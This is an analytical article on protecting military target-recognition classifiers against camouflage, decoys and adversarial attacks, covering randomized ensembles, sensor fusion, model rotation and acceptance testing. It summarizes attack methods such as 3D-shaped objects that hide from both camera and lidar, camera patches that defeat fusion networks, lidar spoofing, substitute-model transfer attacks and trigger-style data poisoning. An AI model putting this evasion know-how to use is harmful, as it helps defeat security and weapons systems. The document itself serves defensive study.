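Choosing networks at random favors the defender when the attacker has to succeed every time. Suppose a truck's paint fools half of a force's networks, and each drone picks a network at random. The truck has an even chance of escaping one drone, but its chance of escaping ten is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If every drone carried the same network and the enemy had captured a copy, the enemy could choose paint that fools it, and the truck might escape all ten.

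The table compares the truck with the drone attack. In both cases, fresh randomness favors the side that needs only one success.

| Number of independent draws | At least one drone gets through (5% chance each) | The truck escapes every time (50% chance each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0001% |

The truck would need paint that fools 93% of the randomly drawn networks to have an even chance of escaping ten drones. A pattern that fools most networks is therefore not good enough for a vehicle that stays in view for long.

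Repeated draws also raise the risk to vehicles that are not targets. If each draw has a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian bus for a military truck, and the force attacks after a single detection, the bus has about a 10% chance of being attacked over ten draws. If the force instead waited until three of the ten draws classified the vehicle as a military truck, it would still find the painted truck 95% of the time, and the risk to the bus would fall to about one in 9,000.

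### When the draws are not independent

These calculations assume that each draw has the same chance of success regardless of the earlier draws. This is true when fresh noise is added to an unchanging image. It is often false in the field, where assuming it usually makes the truck's chances look worse than they are.

There may be fewer independent draws than there seem to be. A drone that picks its network once per flight and then looks at a truck in ten video frames has made one draw, not ten. If the truck's paint fools that network, it will probably do so in most of the frames. The same problem arises if several drones start their random number generators from the same value.

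Patterns also differ in quality. Suppose half of an enemy's patterns fool 90% of the draws and the other half fool only 10%. A truck wearing a randomly chosen pattern escapes ten draws about 17% of the time, because the better patterns escape 35% of the time. Using the average rate of 50% per draw would give 0.1%.

When the members of an ensemble share weaknesses, some altered images fool all of them, and repeated random draws cannot catch those images. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack on the three DVERGE networks, an altered image fooled a random member about 85% of the time on average. If each draw independently had that chance of being fooled, an image would get past ten draws about 20% of the time. But at least 55% of the images fooled all three networks and would therefore get past any number of draws.

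## Combining different kinds of sensor

Networks that read the same camera can share weaknesses, and an image that fools all of them will defeat any vote or random choice among them. A defender can try to avoid this by giving the networks data from different kinds of sensor. A camera uses reflected light to record color and texture. A lidar measures the distance to many points on an object's surface by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves, in less detail, and also measures speed. An infrared camera records heat. Paint can change how a truck looks to a camera, but it doesn't change the truck's shape, its metal or the heat of its engine, so an enemy who wants to hide the truck from every sensor has to alter several physical properties at once.

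Sensor fusion means combining different kinds of sensor. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describes two main kinds of fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule combines the detectors' decisions. In early fusion, one network combines the data from all the sensors before making a decision. Most of the 48 studies attacked only one sensor.

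### A traffic cone that camera and lidar both missed

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a single object that would evade detection by both sensors. They used shape, the one property that affects both. A dent moves the points where laser pulses hit the surface and changes the pixels that the camera records.

They began with a computer model of an ordinary traffic cone, bench or toy car, whose surface consists of many connected points, and altered it in four steps:

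1. Place the object in a recorded road scene, and compute the camera image and the lidar readings that it would produce.
2. Run both detectors and add up their confidence that an object is there.
3. Work out how moving each surface point would change that total, and move the points slightly so that it falls. No point may end up more than 2 centimeters from its original position along any axis.
4. Repeat, with the object at varying positions and angles, until neither detector finds it.

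The attack applies PGD to a shape instead of pixels, with expectation over transformation (EOT) to cover different viewpoints. The lidar detectors divide space into cells and count the points in each. A count jumps when a point crosses from one cell to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve. They also penalized rough surfaces, which are hard to 3D-print.

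The detectors came from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use late fusion. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, because no fusion rule can then recover it from their outputs. In 100 recorded scenes, both detectors missed the altered cones and benches every time and the toy cars 91% to 97% of the time. They had found all the unaltered objects. Random dents of about the same size worked on only 8% of cones, so the attack's success came from the optimization.

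The physical tests were more limited. The team printed a 75-centimeter cube, placed it on a road and drove a lidar-equipped car around it. The lidar detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. The team then lost access to the car, so it tested camera and lidar together on a miniature road, with a cone printed at 1:6.67 scale. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found an ordinary cone at 19 of them. At full scale, these positions would be only 3 to 3.5 meters from the car.

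The best defense that Cao and colleagues tried, smoothing the sensor data, still let the attack succeed 66% of the time, and they did not adapt the attack to that defense.

The attacker in this study knew both detectors fully and had recordings of the road. The objects were small and close, and the team avoided full-size cars because those are much harder to print. A seeker a kilometer away probably couldn't detect 2-centimeter dents, so an enemy hiding a tank would need to make larger changes to its shape.

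### Fooling a combined network through its camera

An attacker may not need to fool every sensor. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six early-fusion networks with patterns that affect only the camera, even though these networks rely mainly on lidar. One of them, BEVFusion, has a mean average precision of 0.58 with lidar alone, 0.33 with cameras alone and 0.66 with both. A patch one meter square on the back of a vehicle lowered the vehicle's average detection score across the six networks from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 that the networks require to report an object.

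The attack works because early fusion mixes the sensors' values. A network that tolerates a camera failure can still be vulnerable to an attack on the camera. Suppose a network computes 0.4 × (camera value) + 0.6 × (lidar value) and reports a vehicle if the result is above 0.5. Normally both values are 1, and so is the result. If the camera fails and its value drops to 0, the result is 0.6 and the network still reports the vehicle. But if an attacker pushes the camera value to −1, the result is 0.2 and the network misses the vehicle, even though the lidar value is correct.

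Two of the six networks were also vulnerable to a patch on the road, which hid nearby cars and pedestrians. It lowered mean average precision from 0.82 to 0.35 on one of them, but the effect almost vanished when the patch was 10 meters away. For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed people near a printed patch and substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames. The average score for the people fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The test used the original lidar recordings, which is reasonable for a flat patch but means that the two sensors did not record the same scene.

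Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, measured how much each sensor contributes to such failures. They changed the colors and shape of a digital traffic cone, moving its surface by up to 10 centimeters, and gave the altered version to the camera, the lidar or both. The table shows the cone's average score, again with a threshold of 0.3.

| Sensor that receives the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
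|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction barely detected the cone when only the camera data changed, although the lidar still recorded an ordinary cone. A late-fusion system with a separate lidar detector would have had a good chance of detecting it. BEVFusion depended more on the lidar in this test. But the patch that Cheng and colleagues put on a vehicle lowered BEVFusion's score from 0.71 to 0.22 through the camera alone, perhaps because the patch could take any color while the changes to the cone were limited.

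An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing which network it faces. When Cui and colleagues adapted the 2021 attack to these networks, it succeeded 72.5% of the time against DeepInteraction but only 3.0% against BEVFusion. The adapted attack needed one cone that worked in every scene, which is harder than designing a cone for one road.

### How the combination rule divides the errors

With late fusion, the defender chooses the rule for combining the sensors' outputs, and that rule determines which kind of deception becomes harder. Suppose an enemy can fool each of two sensors 30% of the time, independently. If the system reports a target when either sensor detects one, a truck stays hidden only when both sensors miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the system requires both detections, the truck stays hidden whenever at least one sensor misses it, which happens 1 − 0.7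 × 0.7 = 51% of the time.

A decoy fools a sensor by making it report a tank that isn't there, so the two figures swap. The table also includes a single sensor and a system that requires detections from any two of its three sensors.

| Rule | Truck stays hidden | Decoy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 30% | 30% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 9% | 51% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 51% | 9% |
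| Three sensors, any two must agree | 22% | 22% |

The two figures add up to 60% in each of the first three rows. A second sensor reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, unless the system does something else when the sensors disagree, such as taking another look or asking a person. Adding a third sensor can reduce both.

The better rule depends on whether a missed target or a false alarm is worse. A base that must not miss an incoming drone would accept a detection from either sensor. A force with few missiles, or one operating near civilians, would require detections from both.

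### When one object fools both sensors

These figures change if the sensors fail together. Suppose the enemy still fools each sensor 30% of the time, but always on the same trucks. Then 30% of trucks stay hidden under either rule, and the second sensor adds nothing.

An object like the altered cone also makes each sensor fail more often. Suppose a fifth of the enemy's trucks carry something that always fools both sensors, and the sensors detect the rest as often as before. If one detection is enough, the share missed is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 27%, three times the original 9%. If the system requires both, the share missed is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.51 = 61%. If every truck carried an object that fooled both sensors at once 90% of the time, the system would miss at least 90% of them under either rule.

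Measured failures show how misleading it can be to assume that detectors fail independently. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) inserted digital pedestrians into recorded driving scenes and tested two detectors, one using a camera and one fusing camera and lidar. Their attack used only the detectors' outputs, with 800 queries for each recorded frame. The fourth column of the table is the product of the second and third, the rate at which both detectors would miss the pedestrian if their failures were independent.

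| Pedestrian | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Altered at random | 14.1% | 35% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| Optimized against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 17.9% | 20.3% |
| Optimized against both | 68% | 96% | 65.3% | 64% |

Multiplying the two detectors' miss rates accurately predicts how often both miss an ordinary pedestrian. For randomly altered pedestrians, both miss nearly three times as often as the product predicts, and almost every pedestrian that escaped the camera detector also escaped the other one. This is partly because both detectors use a camera, so they are not two separate sensors. Li and colleagues also report the best object found for each frame, which favors objects that happen to beat both detectors. Still, a tester who measured the detectors separately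 on ordinary targets would badly underestimate how often they fail together under attack.

In the third row, pedestrians optimized against the camera detector alone escaped the fusion detector only 23% of the time, barely more often than ordinary pedestrians did. Adding lidar therefore helped against an attacker who had prepared only for a camera. Cheng and colleagues' successful camera-only patches are consistent with this, because they optimized the patches against the fusion networks themselves.

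### Radar, infrared and false objects

Even with a third kind of sensor, a single attack can fool them all. Zhu, Miao and colleagues, in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), used two small, cheap objects to hide a vehicle from camera, lidar and radar at the same time. They tested the attack with a real self-driving car, so their result is stronger evidence than the digital experiments.

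Pairs of visible and infrared cameras are closer to what many military drones carry. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a colored patch meant to fool both. A trained model predicts how each color pattern will appear in infrared, so the attacker can optimize the two images together. The attack in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) instead shifts the infrared evidence to one side, because fusion networks rely on an object being in the same place in both images. The shift can cause errors in the network, but it also leaves a mismatch that a separate check could test for.

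Khan and colleagues list as a research gap the lack of defenses that check whether sensors agree. Cheng and colleagues do mention a 2021 method that could raise an alarm when two sensors disagree, but they point out that the system would still have no way to determine which sensor to trust. Such a check also fails to detect an object that fools both sensors in the same way.

Attackers can create false objects as well as hide real ones. Lidar spoofing sends laser pulses into the sensor so that it records points where nothing exists. A 2022 spoofing attack compromised all eight detection systems it was tested on, including ones that also used a camera, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false signals to the camera and the lidar so that both detect the same nonexistent object. This would defeat even a rule that accepts an object only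 when both sensors detect it.

Aiming lasers at a sensor in a fast-moving weapon would be much harder than aiming them at a car. A physical decoy is simpler. A full-size dummy tank with a heater and metal reflectors imitates the shape, heat and radar return of a real one, and its builders don't need to know anything about the networks that will classify it.

### Weapons with more than one kind of sensor

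StormBreaker, an American glide bomb of the 250-pound class, for example, uses millimeter-wave radar and an infrared sensor together in its normal attack mode, which lets it hit moving targets in bad weather, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In other modes, it follows a laser spot on the target or flies to set coordinates.

Official and trade descriptions mostly present the extra sensors as a way to see through weather. Raytheon's program director told Seapower (2020) that no other weapon lets pilots hit moving targets in bad weather, dust or smoke. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-53 StormBreaker (Small Diameter Bomb II)* lists "reduced susceptibility to countermeasures" among the improvements over the previous model. The phrase could refer to decoys or equally to jamming, since the previous model relied on satellite navigation. The phrase also gives no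 measure of how often a decoy or camouflage would succeed.

DOT&E also records that the Navy flew four missions with the bomb in fiscal year 2021, all unsuccessful. A mission can fail for many reasons unrelated to the seeker, so these failures are not evidence about deception either way.

A buyer who wanted such evidence would need to know how the seeker combines radar and infrared. If it finds a target by radar and then confirms it in infrared, it requires both detections, which makes it hard to lure with a decoy but easier to hide from. If it can fall back on one sensor, its behavior depends on which sensors are working.

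### Losing a sensor, and paying for one

Darkness weakens an ordinary camera, while radar still works in fog and rain. An enemy can also disable a sensor deliberately, by jamming the radar or by making smoke that blocks a camera's view. In the two-sensor example, if the system accepts either detection, losing one sensor raises the share of trucks that stay hidden from 9% to 30%. A system that requires both detections stops finding targets unless it switches to the remaining sensor, in which case decoys succeed 30% of the time instead of 9%. An enemy with a jammer and decoys could therefore use the jammer first to make the decoys more effective.

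If a system has three sensors and requires any two to agree, losing one means that both remaining sensors must agree, and the share of trucks that stay hidden rises from 22% to 51%. The defender has to decide in advance whether the rule should change when a sensor fails, and determine whether the weapon can distinguish a jammed sensor from a working one that detects nothing.

Extra sensors also add cost, weight and computation. Cameras are cheaper than lidar or radar, and Cheng and colleagues estimate that a camera on a Tesla costs about $65. On a small drone, a second kind of sensor uses weight that could go to the battery or the explosive, though a 250-pound bomb has more room. Early fusion needs a powerful enough computer and precisely aligned sensors. Developers also need recordings of enemy vehicles made with all the sensors at once, which are scarcer than photographs. *CDUPatch* notes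 that most existing collections of paired visible and infrared images show vehicles at too narrow a range of sizes.

Combining sensors also raises the enemy's costs. A printed patch is enough to attack a camera, but attacks on lidar have needed laser equipment or industrial 3D printers. This favors late fusion that accepts a detection from either sensor, because the enemy must then carry out both attacks. Against an early-fusion network like DeepInteraction, a patch that fools the camera may be enough.

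## Retraining and rotating models

A defender can also limit how long an attack stays useful by changing the models. The defender can retrain the classifier on correctly labeled examples of the enemy's observed tricks, such as photographs of striped trucks. It can also rotate through a pool of models built in advance, whether or not an attack has appeared. A force can also hold a model back until war, so that the enemy cannot study it in peacetime.

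### MTDeep and its fixed set of networks

In computer security, a moving target defense keeps changing a system's configuration, such as its network addresses, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied this idea to neural networks, but its randomized ensemble uses a fixed set of networks.

The tests on handwritten digits used three networks of different designs. The probability of using each network comes from a Stackelberg game in which the defender serves honest users as well as attackers. A defender who expects no attacks always uses the most accurate network, while one who expects many spreads the probability across the networks. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassified under a one-step gradient attack. The last two rows are averages over the networks.

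| Network in use | Attack built on the convolutional network | Attack built on the simple layered network | Attack built on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Simple layered | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Recurrent | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| Equal mix | 72% | 75% | 59% |
| MTDeep's mix (27%, 6% and 67%) | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The best single network misclassifies 88% of the images under its worst attack, while MTDeep's mix misclassifies 71%. With six public ImageNet networks, the mix is 42% accurate under attack, while no single network exceeds 22%.

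When the three digit networks had adversarial training, an equal mix of them gave an error rate of about 23%, compared with 20% for the best network alone. Sengupta and colleagues give 24% for their optimized mix, which must be a mistake, because the defender in their game could use the best network every time and get 20%. Their table of error rates implies about 16% for the optimized mix, but that figure is uncertain because the strongest attack in the table used only 20 images.

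Every attack in these tests targeted a single network. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that an attacker who knows all three to six networks might find one input that fools them all. ARC and the lattice climber search for such inputs.

### Morphence and its expiring pools

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, went further and replaced the whole set. Morphence makes a pool of ten networks from one base network:

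1. Copy the base network and add random noise to its parameters.
2. Retrain the copy on its own version of the training images, for example shifted or rotated by a random amount, until its accuracy recovers.
3. Give some of the copies adversarial training. The tests used five of the ten for handwritten digits, and eight or nine for CIFAR-10.

Morphence runs each image through all ten networks in its pool and returns the answer of the most confident one. It therefore behaves as a fixed classifier until it replaces the pool with a new one after 1,000 queries.

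The defender must build new pools faster than the old ones run out. With K pools in stock, Q queries per pool, t seconds per query and T seconds to build a pool, this requires

K · Q · t > T

If a query takes a tenth of a second, a pool that serves 1,000 queries lasts 100 seconds. If building a pool takes an hour, the defender needs more than 36 pools ready.

Replacing a pool of models after a set number of queries makes sense for an online service, but a drone that classifies 30 images a second would use up a pool in about half a minute. For weapons, it would be better to replace the pool on a fixed schedule or after a reported capture.

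In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) tested the original design and a successor. Their white-box attackers had full access only to the base network, which Morphence never deploys, so the tests measure how well attacks transfer from the base to its copies. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 1% to 41% against the minimal-change Carlini–Wagner attack, but against PGD it was 10.3%, practically the same as the undefended network's 10.1%.

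The successor adds a detector that sends unusual-looking images to the adversarially trained copies. At its stricter setting, accuracy under PGD rose to 52%, and accuracy on clean images was 79%, about four points below the undefended network. This gain comes from the detector, not from any movement of the models, and none of the white-box attacks tried to fool the detector. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, about ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Accuracy above 50% under such large changes suggests that the attack was weak.

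Amich and colleagues tested replacement by building attacks through queries to the first pool of models, then replaying the successful ones on four later pools. On handwritten digits, 87% of these attacks failed, but on CIFAR-10 only 21% did. The copies all come from one base network and the same photographs, so they share most of its weaknesses. Training each copy on its own shifted or rotated images reduced the transfer rate of a one-step attack within a CIFAR-10 pool only from 95% to 86%.

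### When the movement makes no difference

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested MTDeep, Morphence and two similar defenses as malware detectors. Their attackers did not know that the target could change. In the transfer attack, they recorded the target's verdicts on sample files, trained four different types of substitute model on those verdicts, and submitted only altered malware that fooled at least three of the four. On two collections of Android apps, up to 96% of this malware got past the defenses. On a collection of Windows programs, where the attackers could add features but not remove any, at most 42% did.

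Rashid and Such then submitted each successful file 100 times. Files that had evaded MTDeep or Morphence evaded them every time. A randomized ensemble can produce this result if the file fools every member, or if the game assigns nearly all the probability to one network. StratDef, which selects its models partly so that attacks on one model transfer less to the others, did better. Successful files evaded it again 53% of the time on the Windows programs, but 95% of the time on one of the Android collections.

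An attacker who requires an alteration to fool several different substitute models tends to find weaknesses that many models share, and these are the most likely to remain when the defender changes models.

### Retraining against an evader who also retrains

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied a longer contest between a censor and an evader. The censor's classifier identifies encrypted connections from the sizes, directions and timing of their first 30 packets. The evader pads or delays packets so that blocked traffic looks like traffic from a particular permitted application.

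In each round, the evader trains a new disguise generator against a substitute classifier and uses it against the censor's current classifier. The censor then trains a new classifier from scratch. Half of its training data is the original traffic and half is disguised traffic from the latest round, with the correct labels. The table shows how often the disguise worked for NetGuise and two earlier methods, PANTS-BB, which computes changes for each connection, and BAP, whose changes do not depend on the connection.

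| Times the censor has retrained | NetGuise | PANTS-BB | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 61.5% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 23.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 19.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 17.8% | 4.5% |

Retraining helped most against BAP, whose success fell by more than half in the first round. Camouflage may resemble BAP more than NetGuise in this respect, because a crew cannot repaint a truck for each drone that approaches.

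The censor's gains against NetGuise shrank from 19.6 points in the first round to 3.3 in the fourth. If each later gain were also a little over half the previous one, NetGuise's success rate would level off at about 40%. But NetGuise had an unusual advantage in this test because it had access to all 30 packets before altering any. When it had to alter each packet before seeing the next, its success rate averaged 33% against a classifier that had not been retrained.

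The experiment measures how well a fresh attack works against a classifier that has learned from earlier ones. After four rounds, fresh attacks were about half as successful as they had been at first. The experiment does not show whether old disguises kept working, because the evader made new ones every round.

Wu and colleagues also had the classifier read more packets. Reading 50 instead of 30 lowered NetGuise's success from 82.4% to 43.6%, as much as four rounds of retraining, and reading 100 lowered it to 26.1%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed high. The evader still altered only the first 30 packets, so an evader who noticed the change could probably regain some of the lost success.

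### Gmail's file classifier

Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network, to identify the type of an e-mail attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's parameters and used the same ones in Gmail, so anyone could make a white-box attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that they could disguise 90% of files of seven common types by changing 13 bytes, and the files still worked. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own.

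They then tried several ways of making Gmail's private model differ from the public one. The simplest was to retrain the same design from a new random starting point. With 10 bytes changed, attacks built on one such model succeeded against another 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. But an attacker who trained more substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as a direct attack.

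Magika reads 512 bytes from the start, middle and end of each file. Moving these sections to secret positions made attacks harder, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitute models with different positions again succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could also send test files to find the likely positions, which reduced the number of substitutes needed.

The defense that worked best scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally takes ten or more. The network trains on scrambled files, so each key requires its own network. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed this version in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that their earlier attacks no longer work there. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond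 per file.

A force could in principle rotate keys, training a new network for each one. An enemy who captured a drone would get its key, but that key would be of little use against the next version. It is doubtful whether this would work for images. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method succeeds because file types have very different patterns, and that accuracy could fall significantly on harder tasks. Recognizing a distant truck depends on subtle shapes that scrambling might destroy.

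### How often to replace a model

Suppose an adversary needs 30 days to learn a model, and attacks built against one model keep 60% of their effect on the next. If the defender replaces the model every 90 days, the attacks have 60% of their full effect for the first 30 days and full effect for the other 60, for an average of (30 × 0.6 + 60 × 1)/90, or about 87%. If the defender replaces the model every 30 days, the adversary finishes learning each model just as the defender replaces it, so the average is 60%.

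In general, if the enemy needs L days, the defender replaces the model every T days, and old attacks keep a share r of their effect, then

average effect = 1 − (1 − r) · L/T when T is at least L, and r when T is shorter

The table uses L = 30 and three values of r. The smallest and largest are the shares of attacks that still worked after the pool changed in the Morphence tests.

| Replacement every | r = 13% (handwritten digits) | r = 60% | r = 79% (CIFAR-10) |
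|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| 90 days | 71% | 87% | 93% |
| 45 days | 42% | 73% | 86% |
| 30 days | 13% | 60% | 79% |
| 10 days | 13% | 60% | 79% |

Replacing the model more often than every 30 days doesn't reduce the attacker's average success rate any further, because the attacker is already relying entirely on old attacks. Only a successor with different weaknesses can reduce it further, and this helps more when models are replaced more often. Cutting r, the success rate of old attacks on the new model, from 60% to 13% lowers the average by 16 points when models are replaced every 90 days and by 47 points when they are replaced every 30 days.

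The formula assumes r stays the same from one version to the next. It might fall if each model drifted further from the one the enemy had studied, but Morphence's pools would not drift this way because each starts again from the same base. But r might also rise, because the enemy can use every captured model as another substitute. The Gmail results suggest that an attack designed to fool several retired versions would work better on the next version than one designed to fool only the latest. A defender who quickly rotates closely related models may therefore help the enemy find their common weaknesses.

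The 30 days may also be too long, since an enemy who can read the model's parameters and has some practice might need only five days to design and paint a new pattern. Replacing the model every 30 days would then leave the enemy with 93% of full effect when r is 60%. On the other hand, each new attack in the formula regains full effect, whereas the NetGuise evader's new attacks grew weaker as the censor retrained.

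### Models held back until war

Armed forces do something similar with radar and other electronic systems. The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and procedures that help a force if the enemy does not know or understand them beforehand, but that the enemy could exploit or neutralize if it did. A radar might have frequencies or pulse patterns that its crew never transmits in peacetime, so the enemy cannot record them and program its jammers and warning receivers to respond.

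A reserve classifier would rely on the same surprise, but the enemy would learn about it differently. A radar reveals a mode by transmitting in it, so leaving the mode unused protects it. An enemy could steal a classifier's parameters from a developer or a depot even if the force had never used it, so protecting it depends on encryption and on limiting the number of copies.

A reserve network may also surprise an enemy less than a new radar mode would. A jammer may be unable to transmit on an unexpected frequency, whereas attacks on the peacetime network may still work on its replacement. With the numbers used above, the enemy's attacks would have 60% of their full effect at the start of the war and full effect after 30 days. Training the reserve network from a different base model on different images might reduce that 60% considerably. A force with three such networks could switch to a new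 one every 30 days and cover the first 90 days of a war.

### Poisoned data and forgotten skills

A defender who retrains on observed attacks lets the enemy supply part of the training data. In the NetGuise experiment, half of each new classifier's training data came from the evader. The censor labeled all of it correctly, but a force might not be able to label blurred video of vehicles it never inspected as accurately.

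Correct labels would not remove the risk. Suppose an enemy paints a small white square on hundreds of burned-out tanks. Analysts correctly label them as wrecks, and the next classifier learns to associate the square with wrecks. The enemy then paints the square on working tanks. Planting misleading training examples like this is called data poisoning.

Retraining on striped trucks carries a related risk even if the enemy doesn't plan to exploit it. If nearly all the striped vehicles in the new training images are military, the classifier may learn that stripes indicate a target, which would endanger a striped delivery van. Developers can reduce both risks by including striped civilian vehicles and unmarked wrecks, and by checking whether adding or removing a mark changes the classifier's output.

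Retraining can also make a network worse at what it did before, because it changes parameters that older skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual precaution is to mix old examples with the new ones. The censor in the NetGuise experiment kept its original traffic but discarded the disguised traffic from earlier rounds, so a fourth-round classifier might have become vulnerable again to a first-round disguise. Wu and colleagues did not test this. An enemy could exploit such forgetting by returning to an old paint scheme a year later.

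Training on attacks can reduce accuracy on unaltered files too. When Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained Magika against changes of up to 10 bytes, this accuracy fell from 99% to 97%. When they trained it against changes of up to 15 bytes, accuracy fell below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

### Weapons in storage

An online service can replace its model everywhere within hours, but a missile may spend years in a sealed container. To update its model, a technician may have to bring the missile to a workshop, connect it and check it before returning it. Each new version also needs testing before installation.

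Suppose a force has 2,000 stored missiles and can update 50 a week, so a full round takes 40 weeks. If all the missiles get the same version, most get it more than 30 days after the first ones. An enemy who captured one of the first missiles used could therefore have learned the model before most of the others received it. A half-finished update has one advantage, because the enemy faces two versions and does not know which one a particular missile carries.

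Small drones are easier to update, since crews can load new software shortly before a flight. For missiles, a force could install several encrypted models in advance and supply the key for one at launch. An enemy who captured a missile could then read only the model it had used, provided the encryption held and the other keys were stored elsewhere. But models installed five years before a war would not have been trained on vehicles or camouflage the enemy had introduced since.

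## The cost to testing and predictability

A weapon that carries several networks gives its buyer more to test. When a fixed classifier fails a trial, testers can submit the same input again and see the same mistake. If the classifier makes a random choice first, the same input may produce a different result, so the randomness that hinders an enemy also makes failures harder for testers to reproduce.

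### How many trials an acceptance test takes

Suppose a buyer will accept a target classifier only if it is right at least 99% of the time, and wants 95% confidence in that figure. The simplest test is to run n independent trials and reject the classifier if it makes a single mistake. A classifier that is right with probability R passes with probability R^n. The buyer needs enough trials that a classifier no better than 99% would pass at most 5% of the time:

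0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore requires 299 trials without a failure. Showing 99.9% the same way requires 2,995. The trials must be independent, so ten video frames of one truck do not count as ten trials.

Showing 99% for each of five models takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 trials. The buyer does not need a stricter confidence level because there are five tests, since the set passes only if every model passes. If any model is worse than 99%, it will fail its own test, and so the set will fail, at least 95% of the time.

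The test also often rejects good models. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake, but the chance that five such models all do so is only 22%. The buyer could allow each model two mistakes, which would raise the chance that all five pass to 88%. Keeping the same confidence would then require 628 trials per model, or 3,140 in total.

No force will fly that many live missions for one seeker. The Navy flew four missions with StormBreaker in fiscal year 2021. Four flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the weapon works at least 47% of the time. Most of the trials therefore have to use recorded or simulated images, which test the classifier but not the whole weapon.

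### What a test of the mixture can hide

A buyer might try to run fewer trials by testing the random mixture as a single system. The table shows the probability of passing without a mistake under each of the two approaches, for three sets of five models, each equally likely to be used.

| The five models | Mixture passes 299 trials | Every model passes its own 299 trials |
|---|---|---|
| All right 99.9% of the time | 74% | 22% |
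| Four never wrong, one wrong 2% of the time | 30% | 0.2% |
| Four never wrong, one wrong 5% of the time | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

The mixture in the last row is right exactly 99% of the time. The short test would usually reject it, just as it would any other system so close to the limit. If the contract requires 99% accuracy on average, a longer test would show that the mixture meets it, with about 100 mistakes in 10,000 trials, all from the same model.

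If a mixture is wrong a share f of the time and uses a model with probability p, that model can be wrong up to f/p of the time. So if a mixture of five equally likely models is right 99% of the time, each model is certain to be right only 95% of the time. To guarantee 99% for each model, the buyer would have to show that the mixture is right 99.8% of the time, which takes 1,497 trials, two more than testing the models separately.

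The problem is worse for a model that the mixture rarely uses. In the mixture that Rathbun and colleagues computed for CIFAR-10, the hardened vision transformer had a 3.5% chance of being chosen. It would be chosen in only about 10 of 299 trials, and it could be wrong 29% of the time while the mixture as a whole was still right 99% of the time.

Testers can avoid most of this by recording which model made each decision. The 100 mistakes would then point straight to the bad model.

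### Attacks missing from the test

An acceptance test measures how often a classifier fails under the trial conditions, but the enemy chooses its own conditions. Suppose one paint pattern always fools the classifier and appears in one of every 10,000 trials on average. The pattern has only a 3% chance of appearing in 299 trials. The classifier could be right 99.99% of the time in such trials and still miss every truck painted with the pattern. Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least once. If the trial conditions never include the pattern, running more trials will not reveal the failure.

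Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, distinguish two measures relevant to this problem. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that h(x + ε) = y, where h is the classifier, x is an image, y is its true class and ε is a disturbance drawn from some distribution ω. Adversarial robustness equals 1 only if the classifier is right for every disturbance within the limit. Probabilistic robustness can never be lower than adversarial robustness, and its value depends on ω, which earlier work assumed testers know.

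One proposal is to search for the distribution of disturbances that does the most harm. The result lies between the two measures, and in the reported experiments it was lower than the figures from commonly assumed distributions. If the search could use any distribution, the result would equal adversarial robustness, because the worst distribution would put all its weight on the worst disturbance. In practice the search covers only combinations of bell curves within a limit on pixel changes, so it would not find a physical change such as a net hung over a truck.

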